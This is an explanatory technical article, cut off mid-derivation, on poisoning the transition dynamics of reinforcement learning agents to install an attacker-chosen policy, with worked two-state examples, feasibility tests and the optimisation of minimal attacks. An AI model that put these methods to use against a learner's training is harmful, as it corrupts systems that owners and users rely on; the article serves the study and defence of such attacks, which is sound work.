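# Poisoning transition dynamics to install a target policy in a reinforcement learner

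## What it means to change an agent's policy by changing where its actions lead

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. For example, an agent might decide each evening how much stock a warehouse should order. Each order costs or earns money and also determines how much stock the agent has to work with the next day. An action therefore brings an immediate reward and moves the agent into a new situation, from which later rewards follow. A good agent will often accept a smaller immediate reward to reach a better situation.

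An attacker can falsify rewards to make a bad action look good, or leave every reward alone and change where the actions lead, so that an action the agent ought to prefer takes it somewhere bad. Researchers call the second attack poisoning the transition dynamics. Poisoning is an attack on training, so it shapes what the agent learns, whereas a test-time attack fools the agent in use without changing its learned behaviour, for instance by adding noise to a camera image. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), a paper on attacks against training from human feedback, sorts the poisoning attacks on ordinary reinforcement learning by what the attacker alters: the rewards, the agent's actions before they take effect, or the environment itself, which includes the transition dynamics.

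### States, actions and a two-state example

The usual mathematical model of such a problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $R(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and transition dynamics $P(s,a,s')$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. For each state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states add up to 1 and form one row of the transition table. The attacker edits these rows. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action in each state.

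A very small MDP is enough to show most of what matters:

| State | Action | Reward | Chance that High comes next | Chance that Low comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | stay | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| High | leave | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Low | (only one) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The agent has no choice in Low, so there are only two policies, which we can call "stay" and "leave" after their actions in High. Both actions give a reward of 1 and differ only in where they lead. The attacker wants the agent to adopt "leave", the target policy.

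### Two criteria and one score

Whether the agent would choose "leave" unprompted depends on what it maximises. Write $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$, counting from 0. Under the average-reward criterion, the agent maximises its long-run reward per step:

$$\lim_{N\to\infty}\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r_0+r_1+\dots+r_{N-1}}{N}\right]$$

This suits tasks that go round and round without an end, such as inventory management or scheduling. Under the discounted criterion, the agent maximises a sum in which each later step counts less by a factor $\gamma$ below 1:

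$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots\right]$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now.

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, fold the two criteria into a single score:

$$\rho^{\pi}=\sum_{s}\mu^{\pi}(s)\,R(s,\pi(s))$$

The weight $\mu^{\pi}(s)$ measures how much time the agent spends in state $s$ under policy $\pi$. For average reward, it is the long-run fraction of steps spent in $s$. For discounted reward, it is $(1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t\,\mathbb{P}[s_t=s]$, which weights early visits more heavily. The factor $(1-\gamma)$ makes the weights add up to 1, so the discounted score is the ordinary discounted sum multiplied by $(1-\gamma)$, on the same scale as a reward per step.

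In the example, the score is the weight of High, because High gives a reward of 1 and Low gives 0. For average reward, this weight is the fraction of time spent in High, $x$. In the long run, the agent must leave High as often as it returns. Under "leave", $0.5x = 0.5(1-x)$, so $x = 0.5$. Under "stay", $0.1x = 0.5(1-x)$, so $x = 5/6$, or about 0.833. An agent that maximises average reward will therefore choose "stay". Discounting does not help the attacker, since with $\gamma = 0.9$ and an even chance of starting in either state, "leave" again scores 0.5 and "stay" scores 0.781.

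### Why the next state matters: values

Scores rank whole policies. Values explain the ranking state by state. The value of a state, $V^{\pi}(s)$, is the total reward the agent collects from $s$ onwards under $\pi$, discounted where $\gamma$ is below 1, after subtracting the score $\rho^{\pi}$ at every step. (Without the subtraction the total would grow for ever under average reward.) The action value, or Q-value, $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same total for an agent that takes action $a$ once in $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. The two fit together in a Bellman equation, which serves both criteria, with $\gamma = 1$ standing for average reward:

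$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\rho^{\pi}+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,V^{\pi}(s')$$

Suppose the agent follows "leave" and is evaluated by average reward. Then High has value 0.5 and Low has value −0.5. In High, the Q-value of "leave" is also 0.5, while the Q-value of "stay" is $1 - 0.5 + 0.9(0.5) + 0.1(-0.5) = 0.9$. Choosing "stay" once and "leave" from then on therefore gains the agent 0.4. An agent that always stays makes this gain on every step it spends in High, which is five steps out of six, so its average gain is $0.4 \times 5/6 = 0.333$, the difference between the two scores. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic et al., 2020) uses the general form of this identity throughout its proofs.

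Even if the attacker cannot change the rewards, it can change an action's Q-value through the last term of the Bellman equation, where the transition probabilities multiply the values of the next states. If the attacker moves 0.1 of probability in the "stay" row from High to Low, the Q-value of "stay" drops by 0.1, because the two states differ in value by 1. This difference between the values of the best and worst states under the target policy is the value span. When it is zero, all states have the same value, so changing where a non-target action leads does not change its Q-value.

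Both papers also assume that the MDP is ergodic, meaning that every policy keeps returning to every state. Under average reward, this makes a policy's score independent of where the agent starts. It also gives every state a positive weight, so a wrong action in any state lowers the agent's average reward. Without the assumption, two policies that differ only in a state the agent never visits would have identical scores, and no attacker could make one score higher than the other. Similarly, if Low never led back to High, the agent would eventually get stuck in Low, and both policies would have the same average reward of zero.

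Many real tasks break the assumption. For example, a robot that falls down the stairs may be unable to try again. In *Transferable Environment Poisoning*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021) observe that the 2020 attack on average reward suits cyclic tasks with no terminal state, and they design their own attack for episodic tasks.

### What the attacker wants, and from whom

Write $\pi_\dagger$ for the target policy and $\widehat{M}$ for the MDP after poisoning. The attacker succeeds if

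$$\rho(\pi_\dagger,\widehat{M})\;\ge\;\rho(\pi,\widehat{M})+\epsilon\qquad\text{for every other policy }\pi.$$

The margin $\epsilon$ rules out ties. With $\epsilon = 0$, another policy could be as good as the target policy, and the agent might pick either.

Suppose the attacker changes the "stay" row so that the action keeps the agent in High with probability 0.3 instead of 0.9. The fraction of time in High under "stay" falls to $0.5/(0.7+0.5)$, or 0.417. "Leave" still scores 0.5, so it is now better by 0.083, which is enough for a margin of 0.05 but not 0.1. The attacker has not changed the rewards or where "leave" leads. In other environments, a change of this kind may not exist.

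The condition has a different practical meaning for each of the two kinds of victim that Rakhsha and colleagues consider.

An offline planner receives a complete MDP and computes the best policy for it, typically by dynamic programming. The attacker replaces this MDP with an altered one before planning starts, and the real environment need not change. If the agent then carries out its plan in the original two-state world, it earns 0.5 per step instead of the 0.833 it could have earned, a loss of 40 percent, even though it reasoned correctly from the model it was given. Agents that plan often learn their model from recorded data, and Rakhsha and colleagues note that their results also apply to an attacker who poisons such data. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) studies this kind of attack on present-day planning agents and warns that small changes to the learned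 transitions can grow into large errors over a long planning horizon.

An online learner starts with no information about the rewards or transitions. At each step it picks an action based on what it has observed, receives a reward and moves to the next state. The attacker intervenes after the action and draws that next state from the poisoned row. In the poisoned example, a learner that tries "stay" ends up in Low seven times out of ten. Its observations during training are accurate, because it really is in Low and really earns nothing there, but it is false to assume that the environment would behave the same way without the attacker.

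A learner may never settle on one policy, so the condition on scores cannot directly measure the attack's success. Rakhsha and colleagues instead measure the share of steps on which the learner's action differs from the target policy's, which the attacker tries to minimise. Their guarantees require a learner that performs well. Under average reward, its regret (the shortfall against what the best policy would have earned) must grow more slowly than the number of steps. Under discounted reward, they judge performance by the number of steps on which the learner takes an action that no near-optimal policy would take. The attack depends on the learner's performance because a learner that optimises badly will also be bad at finding the policy the attacker has planted.

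### What the attacker knows and controls

In both settings the attacker knows the full original MDP. Even an attacker who cannot alter the rewards needs to know them, because they determine the values of the states, which the attacker uses to decide where to send the agent. Rakhsha and colleagues call the assumption of full knowledge standard in the literature, though it is also the most demanding one they make.

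They assume much less about the agent. The attacker knows only that the agent optimises in one of the ways just described, not its algorithm or internal parameters. Xu and colleagues write that existing training-time attacks, including the 2020 attack, presuppose full knowledge of the victim's learning algorithm and policy. That description does not fit the 2020 attack, which requires a model of the environment but can treat the learner as a black box.

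The attacker may rewrite any row of the transition table, provided that each probability stays at least $\delta$ times its original value. The retention parameter $\delta$ is above zero, which ensures that the poisoned MDP stays ergodic. The planner treats the altered model as the true one, and the learner treats the altered feedback as true feedback, so the attacker does not need to account for any defence.

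### When transitions are the natural lever

Changing rewards is often simpler than changing an environment's transitions if the attacker has access to the reward signal, but the transitions can be easier to reach. Rakhsha and colleagues give inventory management as an example. The state is the stock on hand, which changes with market supply and demand. A rival who places or withholds large orders changes what follows from each of the firm's decisions, without needing access to the accounts from which the firm computes its profit. Their other example is a conversational agent, whose state is the history of the conversation. The other speaker writes much of that history.

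The 2021 paper also mentions Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that hostile Twitter users corrupted within hours of first interacting with it. Tay is a less clear-cut example of a dynamics attack because the users' messages affected both rewards and transitions.

When an agent computes its rewards internally, an outsider may be able to change only the transitions. Xu and colleagues describe robots whose rewards depend on the configuration of embedded sensors, which neither clients nor attackers can access. They borrow a standard example of a man making breakfast, for whom the reward of the same action varies with his hunger and mood. An outsider who can't change either can still move the cereal. Rakhsha and colleagues likewise conclude that if an agent derives its reward from the current state, reward poisoning does not apply and an attacker can poison only the transitions.

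These arguments concern access, and the experiments behind them are much simpler than a market or a robot. The 2020 simulations use a chain of four states and a navigation task with nine, plus a chain of 100 states to measure computing time. The attacker in the formal model can also set each transition probability separately, which a market manipulator could hardly do. The 2021 paper acknowledges that real attackers may face tighter constraints on what they can change.

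### From teaching to poisoning

The mathematics of this attack comes from work on teaching. In *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, Zhang and Parkes (2008) asked how an "interested party" could influence an agent that it cannot command, as a teacher does with gold stars or a firm does with discounts. In their model, the interested party can add limited rewards to states but cannot add punishments, and the agent then optimises the combined rewards. The interested party wants whichever policy serves it best among those it can induce within the reward limit, rather than a particular policy chosen in advance. Zhang and Parkes proved that finding this policy is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly.

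The problem is much easier when the desired policy is fixed in advance. For this version, *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) gives a linear program that applies when the interested party knows the agent's rewards, and a method for inferring unknown rewards from how the agent responds to incentives. Like the poisoner, the interested party tries to make a given policy the best one available so that the agent will adopt it.

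A year later, in *Cultivating Desired Behaviour*, Rabinovich, Dufton and colleagues (2010) let a teacher make small changes, or "tweaks", to the transitions and left the learner's rewards unchanged. They named the method behaviour cultivation and compared it to teaching a child to ride a bicycle. Demonstrations do little and promises of candy do not help the child balance, so the parent fits safety wheels, which change what happens when the child leans, and gradually raises them.

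The teacher adjusts the dynamics between rounds of the learner's computation, minimising a combined measure of how far the learner's policy is from the desired one and how far the altered dynamics are from the original. The experiments used a four-by-four grid of cells with random elevations, and the learner used policy iteration, a standard planning algorithm. In one test the teacher only helped, and the learner found its own best route in three rounds instead of four. In another the teacher's target was a route along the edges of the grid, although the shortest path ran through the middle. The learner adopted the detour in four rounds. This took 7.17 units of teacher effort by the paper's measure, compared with 2.15 for helping. The average change to an entry of the transition table was 0.058 in the first round and 0.036 in the last.

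In a smaller test on a two-by-two grid, Rabinovich and colleagues wanted the learner to take the long way round to an adjacent goal. They argued that no reward scheme of the kind then in use could achieve this. Rewards would have to rise along the path to keep the learner moving, but then the goal would have the highest reward and the learner would step straight into it. They did produce the detour by changing the dynamics. Their argument holds for rewards attached to states, as in the work of Zhang and Parkes, but not for an attacker who can set a separate reward for each action in each state. Rakhsha and colleagues later proved that such an attacker can always install the target policy.

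Rakhsha and colleagues stated in 2020 that existing work on poisoning attacks against reinforcement learning had manipulated only rewards, and they presented the manipulation of transitions as a key novelty. That is wrong as it stands, because Rabinovich and colleagues had manipulated transitions in their 2010 paper. The 2010 paper describes a teacher and never an attacker, but the earlier "poisoning attacks" that the 2020 paper lists include both of the incentive papers by Zhang and Parkes, which are also about teaching. By that standard the 2010 paper belongs on the list, and its four-by-four test resembles an attack because the target policy is one the learner would not have chosen for itself. Its omission from the 2020 reference list looks like an oversight. Rakhsha and colleagues repeated the claim in 2021. In the same year, Xu and colleagues credited behaviour cultivation as their inspiration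 and classed it with environment poisoning, though they were well placed to know of it because Zinovi Rabinovich is an author of both papers.

The 2020 paper by Rakhsha and colleagues added theory. Rabinovich and colleagues had a numerical method and demonstrated it on one known learning algorithm, but they did not guarantee that a suitable tweak exists. Rakhsha and colleagues gave conditions under which the attack must succeed and bounds on the size of the changes it requires. They also covered average reward and learners whose algorithm the attacker does not know. Their 2021 extension added the discounted criterion, and so covered common algorithms such as Q-learning, which estimates Q-values directly from experience. It also let the attacker change rewards and transitions together. Rakhsha and colleagues acknowledge in both versions that an attacker who can change only the transitions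 can fail outright.

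## Checking whether changed transitions alone can make the target policy best

Before working out how large an attack must be, an assessor has to establish whether one is possible. It is possible if, with the rewards unchanged, some transition probabilities make the target policy beat every other policy by the margin $\epsilon$.

Checking even one proposed set of probabilities seems to take a lot of work. An MDP with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions has $|A|^{|S|}$ policies, so there are $|A|^{|S|}-1$ alternatives to the target policy. The four-state chain in the simulations by Rakhsha and colleagues has two actions per state, which gives 15 alternatives. Their 100-state version has about $1.3\times10^{30}$, too many to check one by one.

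### Comparing the target policy with its neighbours

The target policy only needs to be compared with its neighbours, which are far fewer than all the other policies. The neighbour $\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}$ follows the target policy everywhere except in state $s$, where it takes a different action $a$. There are $|S|(|A|-1)$ neighbours, which is 4 for the short chain and 100 for the long one. Rakhsha and colleagues proved (Lemma 1) that the target policy beats every other policy by at least $\epsilon$ if and only if it beats every neighbour by at least $\epsilon$. Their 2021 extension proves the same for discounted reward.

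The proof relies on an identity that connects scores to Q-values. Take any policy $\pi$ and a rival $\pi'$. Write out the Bellman equation for $Q^{\pi}(s,\pi'(s))$, multiply it by the rival's weight $\mu^{\pi'}(s)$, and add up over all states:

$$\sum_s\mu^{\pi'}(s)\,Q^{\pi}(s,\pi'(s))=\rho^{\pi'}-\rho^{\pi}+\gamma\sum_{s,s'}\mu^{\pi'}(s)\,P(s,\pi'(s),s')\,V^{\pi}(s')$$

Under average reward, $\gamma=1$ and the last sum simplifies to $\sum_{s'}\mu^{\pi'}(s')V^{\pi}(s')$, because in the long run the share of time spent in a state equals the share of steps that lead into it. Rearranging gives

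$$\rho^{\pi}-\rho^{\pi'}=\sum_s\mu^{\pi'}(s)\left[V^{\pi}(s)-Q^{\pi}(s,\pi'(s))\right].$$

Discounting adds a term for the starting states. This term is zero because the values have the score subtracted at every step and so average to zero over the starting states.

When the rival is a neighbour of the target policy, the two policies agree in every state but one, and a single term of the sum survives:

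$$\rho^{\pi_\dagger}-\rho^{\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}}=\mu^{\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}}(s)\left[V^{\pi_\dagger}(s)-Q^{\pi_\dagger}(s,a)\right]$$

The bracketed term is what the agent loses each time it deviates in $s$, and the weight in front is how often it can deviate there.

Now suppose that the target policy beats every neighbour by $\epsilon>0$. Every bracket is then positive, so each single deviation loses something. Any other policy combines such deviations, and in an ergodic MDP it visits every state where it deviates, so it scores less than the target policy. This shows that the target policy is best, but not yet that it is best by $\epsilon$. A policy with many deviations may visit each of those states less often than the corresponding neighbour does, so it is not obvious that its losses add up to at least $\epsilon$.

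To settle this, Rakhsha and colleagues undo the deviations one at a time. A policy that differs from the target in $k$ states scores lower than the target, so by the identity, with values now computed under that policy, switching to the target's action is an improvement in at least one of those states. Making that switch does not lower the score and leaves $k-1$ differences. Repeating this leads to a policy with one difference, which is a neighbour of the target and therefore scores at least $\epsilon$ less. The original policy scored no more than this neighbour, so it also falls short of the target by at least $\epsilon$.

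The shortcut can fail without ergodicity. For example, the target policy might never open a certain door, but would take a harmful action in the room behind it. Changing only the decision to open the door leads to that harmful action, and changing only the action in the room has no effect because the agent never gets there. Making both changes might still earn a large reward, which a comparison with neighbours would miss. In an ergodic MDP, the agent sometimes reaches the room whatever its policy, so switching to the better action there raises its score without any other change. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) allows for states that the agent never visits, which required proving replacements for the lemma.

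Their paper also shows that a quick way to check an attack may be little help in finding one. The attacker controls a second agent whose actions affect the victim's rewards and transitions. If the MDP is ergodic, comparing neighbouring policies is enough to check any proposed behaviour for this second agent, but deciding whether a successful behaviour exists is still NP-hard.

### The gap that an attack must close

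In the original environment some neighbours usually beat the target policy, or lose to it by too little. Rakhsha and colleagues measure the shortfall by

$$\chi_\epsilon(s,a)=\max\left\{0,\;\frac{\rho^{\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}}-\rho^{\pi_\dagger}+\epsilon}{\mu^{\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}}(s)}\right\}$$

for each action $a$ that the target policy does not take in $s$. Dividing by the visit frequency turns a difference in scores into a difference in Q-values, which is the quantity an attacker can work on directly. With $\epsilon=0$, the gap is the amount by which the Q-value of $a$ exceeds the value of the state.

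In the two-state example, the only alternative to "leave" is "stay", which is a neighbour. Under average reward, dividing the score difference by the visit frequency gives $\chi_0=0.333/0.833=0.4$, which matches the gain from a single "stay" computed from the Q-values. For a margin of 0.1, the gap grows to $0.433/0.833=0.52$.

An attacker who can set rewards freely can close such a gap by lowering rewards. Rakhsha and colleagues lower the reward of every non-target action by $\chi_\epsilon(s,a)$ and change nothing else. In the example, the reward for "stay" drops from 1 to 0.48, which lowers its score to $0.48\times5/6=0.4$, so "leave" scores 0.1 higher. The same method works for every target policy and every margin, so an attack on rewards always has a solution.

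However, reward attacks can fail when rewards are bounded, as Mohammadi and colleagues note. If the attacker in the example could lower the reward for "stay" by at most 0.3 and change nothing else, it could not close the gap of 0.4. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for linear MDPs, in which each reward is a weighted sum of features of the state and action. The attacker can only choose new weights, of limited size, and must leave the rewards for the target policy's actions unchanged. Making one action look worse may therefore affect many others. The test computes the largest Q-value advantage that the attacker can give the target policy in all the states that policy visits. If this is positive, the attacker can steer the learner with changes per episode that shrink towards zero. If not, no attack with such small changes can be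 relied on, even when the learner uses a standard algorithm with no defences.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried the test on linear representations learned from three simulated control tasks: a running robot, a car on a hill and a pendulum. The attack brought the learner to the target policy in 97 to 100 percent of the cases predicted to be vulnerable, depending on the task, and failed in 88 to 93 percent of those predicted to be robust. The theory applies to the learned representation, and the researchers caution that it may not carry over to the original task.

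### What limits an attack on transitions

Transitions affect a Q-value only through the values of the states they lead to, and this limits a transition attack even when the attacker can rewrite the probabilities almost at will. Consider first a non-target-only attack, which leaves the rows for the target's own actions unchanged. The target policy then has the same score and the same values as before. If the attacker replaces the row for another action $a$ with $\widehat{P}(s,a,\cdot)$, the Q-value changes by

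$$\widehat{Q}^{\pi_\dagger}(s,a)-Q^{\pi_\dagger}(s,a)=\gamma\sum_{s'}\left[\widehat{P}(s,a,s')-P(s,a,s')\right]V^{\pi_\dagger}(s').$$

Both rows add up to 1, so the attacker can only move probability between next states. Moving probability $m$ from one state to another changes the Q-value by $\gamma m$ times the difference between the two states' values. That difference is at most the value span, and $m$ is at most 1, so the total change is at most $\gamma$ times the span. If $\chi_0(s,a)$ is at least that large for some action, an assessor can rule out a non-target-only attack without further calculation.

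In the example under average reward, the span is 1 and the gap is 0.4, so the attack passes this first check. Redirecting "stay" entirely to Low would lower its Q-value from 0.9 to 0, below the Q-value of 0.5 for "leave".

An attacker who also rewrites the rows for the target's own actions can change the values and may widen the span. This does not help if all rewards are equal, since every policy then has the same score whatever the transitions. Nearly equal rewards also limit the attacker. A score is a weighted average of rewards, so two scores can differ by at most the largest reward minus the smallest. If all rewards lie between 0.95 and 1, for example, no change to the transitions can produce a margin of 0.1.

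The same equations rule out some attacks in environments where rewards vary a great deal. Suppose the target policy earns the same reward $r$ in every state. Its values are then all zero, whatever the transitions, and the Q-value of any other action is $R(s,a)-r$. If some action has a reward above $r$ in some state, the agent gains by deviating there, and the attacker cannot prevent this by changing transitions. For instance, if an ordering rule earned a warehouse the same profit at every stock level, and some other order earned more immediately at one of those levels, a rival could not get the agent to adopt the rule by disrupting supplies.

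### A sufficient condition for success

For a margin $\epsilon$, it is not enough to push the Q-value of every other action below the value of the state. By the neighbour identity, the loss from one deviation, multiplied by how often the neighbour policy visits $s$, must come to at least $\epsilon$. The attack changes this visit frequency as well. If the altered action sends the agent far away, the agent takes longer to return to $s$ and has fewer chances to repeat the mistake, so each mistake must cost more. Under average reward, Rakhsha and colleagues calculate the frequency from $T(s',s)$, the expected number of steps that the target policy needs to get from $s'$ to $s$:

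$$\frac{1}{\widehat{\mu}^{\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}}(s)}=1+\sum_{s'\neq s}\widehat{P}(s,a,s')\,T(s',s)$$

The formula uses the target policy's travel times because a neighbour behaves exactly like the target policy until it is back in $s$.

Their Theorem 2, from 2020, turns this into a simpler test for average reward. The attack has a solution if every non-target action either has $\chi_\epsilon(s,a)=0$, so that it already loses by enough, or satisfies

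$$R(s,\pi_\dagger(s))-R(s,a)+B(s)-V_{\min}-\delta\,\mathrm{sp}(V)\;\ge\;\epsilon\,(1+D).$$

The difference $R(s,\pi_\dagger(s))-R(s,a)$ is the immediate advantage of the target's action, and it is negative if the other action has a higher reward. $B(s)$ is the average value of the next state when the agent follows the target policy, and $V_{\min}$ is the value of the worst state. Their difference is the future loss that the attacker can inflict by sending the agent to the worst state. The term $\delta\,\mathrm{sp}(V)$, where $\mathrm{sp}(V)$ is the value span, accounts for the fraction $\delta$ of each original probability that the attacker must leave in place. On the right, $D$ is the longest expected travel time between any two states under the target policy. The visit frequency is never below $1/(1+D)$, so a deviation never has to be worse than the target's action by more than $\epsilon(1+D)$.

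In their proof, Rakhsha and colleagues construct an attack. They choose the state with the lowest value under the target policy, call it a sink, and redirect the actions that threaten the target policy towards it. Despite the name, the agent leaves the sink by following the target policy, whose transitions the attacker has not changed. The loss comes from the poor rewards the agent collects before it recovers.

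In the example, the sink is Low. Let $p$ be the probability that the altered "stay" keeps the agent in High. The Q-value of "stay" is then exactly $p$, so each deviation costs $0.5-p$. Getting from Low back to High takes 2 steps on average, so the visit frequency is $1/(1+2(1-p))$. Multiplying the two gives the margin by which "leave" wins:

$$\frac{0.5-p}{3-2p}$$

The margin is largest at $p=0$, where it is $1/6$, or about 0.167. Since $\delta$ must be above zero, an attacker who leaves the target's own transitions alone can approach this margin but not reach it. To get a margin of 0.1, the attacker must reduce $p$ to 0.25 or less. The original probability was 0.9 and $p$ must stay at or above $0.9\delta$, so this is possible for any $\delta$ up to $0.25/0.9$, or about 0.278.

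The sufficient condition is stricter. Both actions give a reward of 1, so the immediate advantage is zero. "Leave" is equally likely to lead to High (value 0.5) and to Low (value −0.5), so $B$ is zero too. With $V_{\min}=-0.5$, a span of 1 and $D=2$, the condition becomes $0.5-\delta\ge0.3$, or $\delta\le0.2$. For $\delta$ between 0.2 and 0.278, the condition fails but the attack still works, so failing the condition does not show that the environment is safe.

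The difference comes from two simplifications in the condition. It assumes that all the probability the attacker must leave in place leads to the best state, although a tenth of it leads to Low. It also uses the lowest possible visit frequency, 1/3, but the agent visits High 40 percent of the time when $p=0.25$.

In an appendix, Rakhsha and colleagues give an exact test that avoids both simplifications. The attacker sends as much probability as $\delta$ allows to the state with the smallest $V^{\pi_\dagger}(s')+\epsilon\,T(s',s)$, where the second term is zero if $s'$ is $s$. A state with a slightly higher value may therefore suit the attacker better than the lowest-value state if the agent returns from it to $s$ sooner. The assessor then checks whether the action loses by enough. Each altered row affects only one neighbour's score, so the assessor can test the actions one at a time, and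 a single failure rules out a non-target-only attack.

An attacker who can also improve the transitions of the target policy's own actions may still succeed, and can often achieve a much larger margin. In the example with $\delta=0.2$, changing only the "stay" row gives a margin of at most 0.121. If the attacker also changes "leave" so that it leads to High with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5, "leave" scores 0.833 and "stay" scores 0.379, a margin of 0.454.

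There is no comparably simple exact test for these broader attacks. Mohammadi and colleagues remark that nobody had formally analysed how hard it is to decide whether a transition-only attack exists. In their simulations on the four-state chain, Rakhsha and colleagues report that transition attacks became infeasible for margins above 0.85, while reward attacks worked at every margin tested, up to 1. In the later experiments, with $\gamma=0.99$, they give the limit as 0.75. Both searches used a heuristic that generates a pool of improved transitions for the target's own actions and then solves the non-target-only problem for each. This heuristic can miss solutions, so the true limits could be higher.

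### How discounting weakens the attack

A transition attack has less effect on an agent with a smaller $\gamma$, because $\gamma$ discounts everything after the current step but not the immediate reward. This effect is hard to see in the original example because both actions give a reward of 1 in High, so the agent's choice depends only on where they lead. If "stay" leads to High less often than "leave" does, "leave" is better for any $\gamma$ above zero, though its margin shrinks as $\gamma$ falls.

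Suppose instead that "leave" pays only 0.8 in High while "stay" still pays 1. Low still pays nothing, and the attacker again leaves the target's own rows alone. Under "leave", both states lead to High and Low with equal probability, so their values differ only by the immediate reward, 0.8. If the altered "stay" keeps the agent in High with probability $p$, then

$$Q(\text{leave})-Q(\text{stay})=-0.2+0.8\,\gamma\,(0.5-p).$$

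For "leave" to be better, this must be positive, which requires

$$p<0.5-\frac{0.25}{\gamma}.$$

The right-hand side is 0.25 under average reward and reaches zero at $\gamma=0.5$. When $\gamma$ is 0.5 or lower, "stay" would be the better choice even if it always led to Low, because the extra 0.2 now is worth more to the agent than avoiding Low on the next step.

The table compares the two versions of the example. The margins for $\gamma$ below 1 assume an even chance of starting in either state.

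| $\gamma$ | Equal pay: upper limit on the margin | "Leave" pays 0.8: "stay" must keep the agent in High with probability below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (average reward) | 0.167 | 0.250 |
| 0.9 | 0.155 | 0.222 |
| 0.7 | 0.130 | 0.143 |
| 0.5 | 0.100 | impossible |

The threshold of 0.5 applies only to non-target-only attacks. If the attacker could rewrite every row, with $\delta$ close to zero, "leave" could keep the agent in High almost permanently, giving a discounted sum of nearly $0.8/(1-\gamma)$. "Stay" could send it to Low almost permanently, giving a sum of little more than 1. The attack would then work for any $\gamma$ above 0.2. Both thresholds are far below the discount factor of 0.99 that Rakhsha and colleagues used in their experiments. At 0.99, even the non-target-only attack needs only $p<0.247$, almost the same bound as under average reward.

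## Finding the smallest change to the transitions

Even when an attack is possible, it may need changes so large that the attacker could not make or hide them. Rakhsha and colleagues therefore look for the poisoned transitions closest to the original ones. If the attacker leaves the target policy's rows alone, a standard solver finds the exact answer in about a second for an environment with 100 states. If the attacker may change every row, their method takes about two minutes and finds only an approximate answer.

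### How to measure the size of a change

Write $P$ for the original transitions and $\widehat{P}$ for the poisoned ones. The change to a single row is the sum of the absolute changes to its entries:

$$c(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\left|\widehat{P}(s,a,s')-P(s,a,s')\right|$$

This counts moved probability twice, once where the attacker removes it and once where the attacker adds it. Moving 0.1 from High to Low changes the row by 0.2, and no row can change by more than 2.

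The cost of the whole attack combines the rows in an $\ell_p$-norm:

$$\|\widehat{P}-P\|_p=\Big(\sum_{s,a}c(s,a)^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With $p=1$, the size of the attack is the sum of all the row changes. As $p$ grows, the largest change counts for more, and with $p=\infty$ the size is just the largest row change. If an attacker changes ten rows by 0.5 each, the size is 5 with $p=1$ and 0.5 with $p=\infty$. Rakhsha and colleagues consider $p=\infty$ the most suitable choice for attacks on a planner.

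### The optimisation problem

The attacker chooses the poisoned rows to minimise this cost. For the scores to be right, the problem must also keep track of how often each policy visits each state, because changing the transitions changes those frequencies. The visit frequencies $\widehat{\mu}$ are therefore unknowns too. In the notation of the 2021 paper, which covers both criteria, the problem is:

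$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{\widehat{P},\,\widehat{\mu}}\quad & \|\widehat{P}-P\|_p\\
\text{subject to}\quad
& \widehat{\mu}^{\pi}(s')=(1-\gamma)\,d_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s}\widehat{\mu}^{\pi}(s)\,\widehat{P}(s,\pi(s),s')\\
& \sum_{s}\widehat{\mu}^{\pi_\dagger}(s)\,R(s,\pi_\dagger(s))\;\ge\;\sum_{s}\widehat{\mu}^{\pi}(s)\,R(s,\pi(s))+\epsilon\\
& \widehat{P}(s,a,s')\ge\delta\,P(s,a,s')
\end{aligned}
$$

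Each row of $\widehat{P}$ must also add up to 1.

The first line of constraints defines the visit frequencies for the target policy and each of its neighbours, where $d_0(s')$ is the probability of starting in $s'$. Under average reward, $\gamma=1$ and the $d_0$ term disappears, so the agent must arrive in each state as often as it is there. The second line is the margin constraint for each neighbour. The third requires the attacker to keep at least a fraction $\delta$ of every original transition probability.

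Comparing the target policy only with its neighbours keeps the number of constraints manageable, but the problem is still large. The 100-state chain with two actions has 200 rows of 100 probabilities each, or 20,000 unknowns. The target policy and its 100 neighbours add 10,100 unknown visit frequencies.

If $\delta$ is very small, the poisoned environment can have states that the agent takes a long time to leave. For example, if "leave" kept the agent in High with probability 0.999, the agent would stay there for about 1,000 steps at a time. The long-run average would then be a poor estimate of what the agent earns over a few hundred steps. Rakhsha and colleagues recommend considering the length of the task when setting $\delta$, but leave the details to future work. Their simulations use $\delta=0.0001$, which hardly restricts the attacker.

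### Why transitions are harder to optimise than rewards

A minimisation problem is convex if the average of any two allowed solutions is also allowed and has an objective value no higher than the average of theirs. A solver can then improve a solution until no small change helps, and the result is the best solution overall. In a non-convex problem, the same procedure can stop at a solution that is only the best among those nearby.

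Finding the smallest change to the rewards is a convex problem. The transitions stay unchanged, so the attacker can calculate every visit frequency in advance. In the two-state example, the agent spends half its time in High under "leave" and five sixths under "stay". The margin constraint therefore compares weighted sums of the unknown rewards, with these known frequencies as weights. If two reward tables satisfy the constraint, so does their average.

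When the attacker changes transitions, the first line of constraints multiplies unknown visit frequencies by unknown probabilities. Suppose the attacker changes only the "stay" row, and let $x$ be the probability that "stay" keeps the agent in High. Under average reward, the frequency $\mu$ with which the "stay" policy visits High must satisfy

$$\mu=\mu x+0.5(1-\mu).$$

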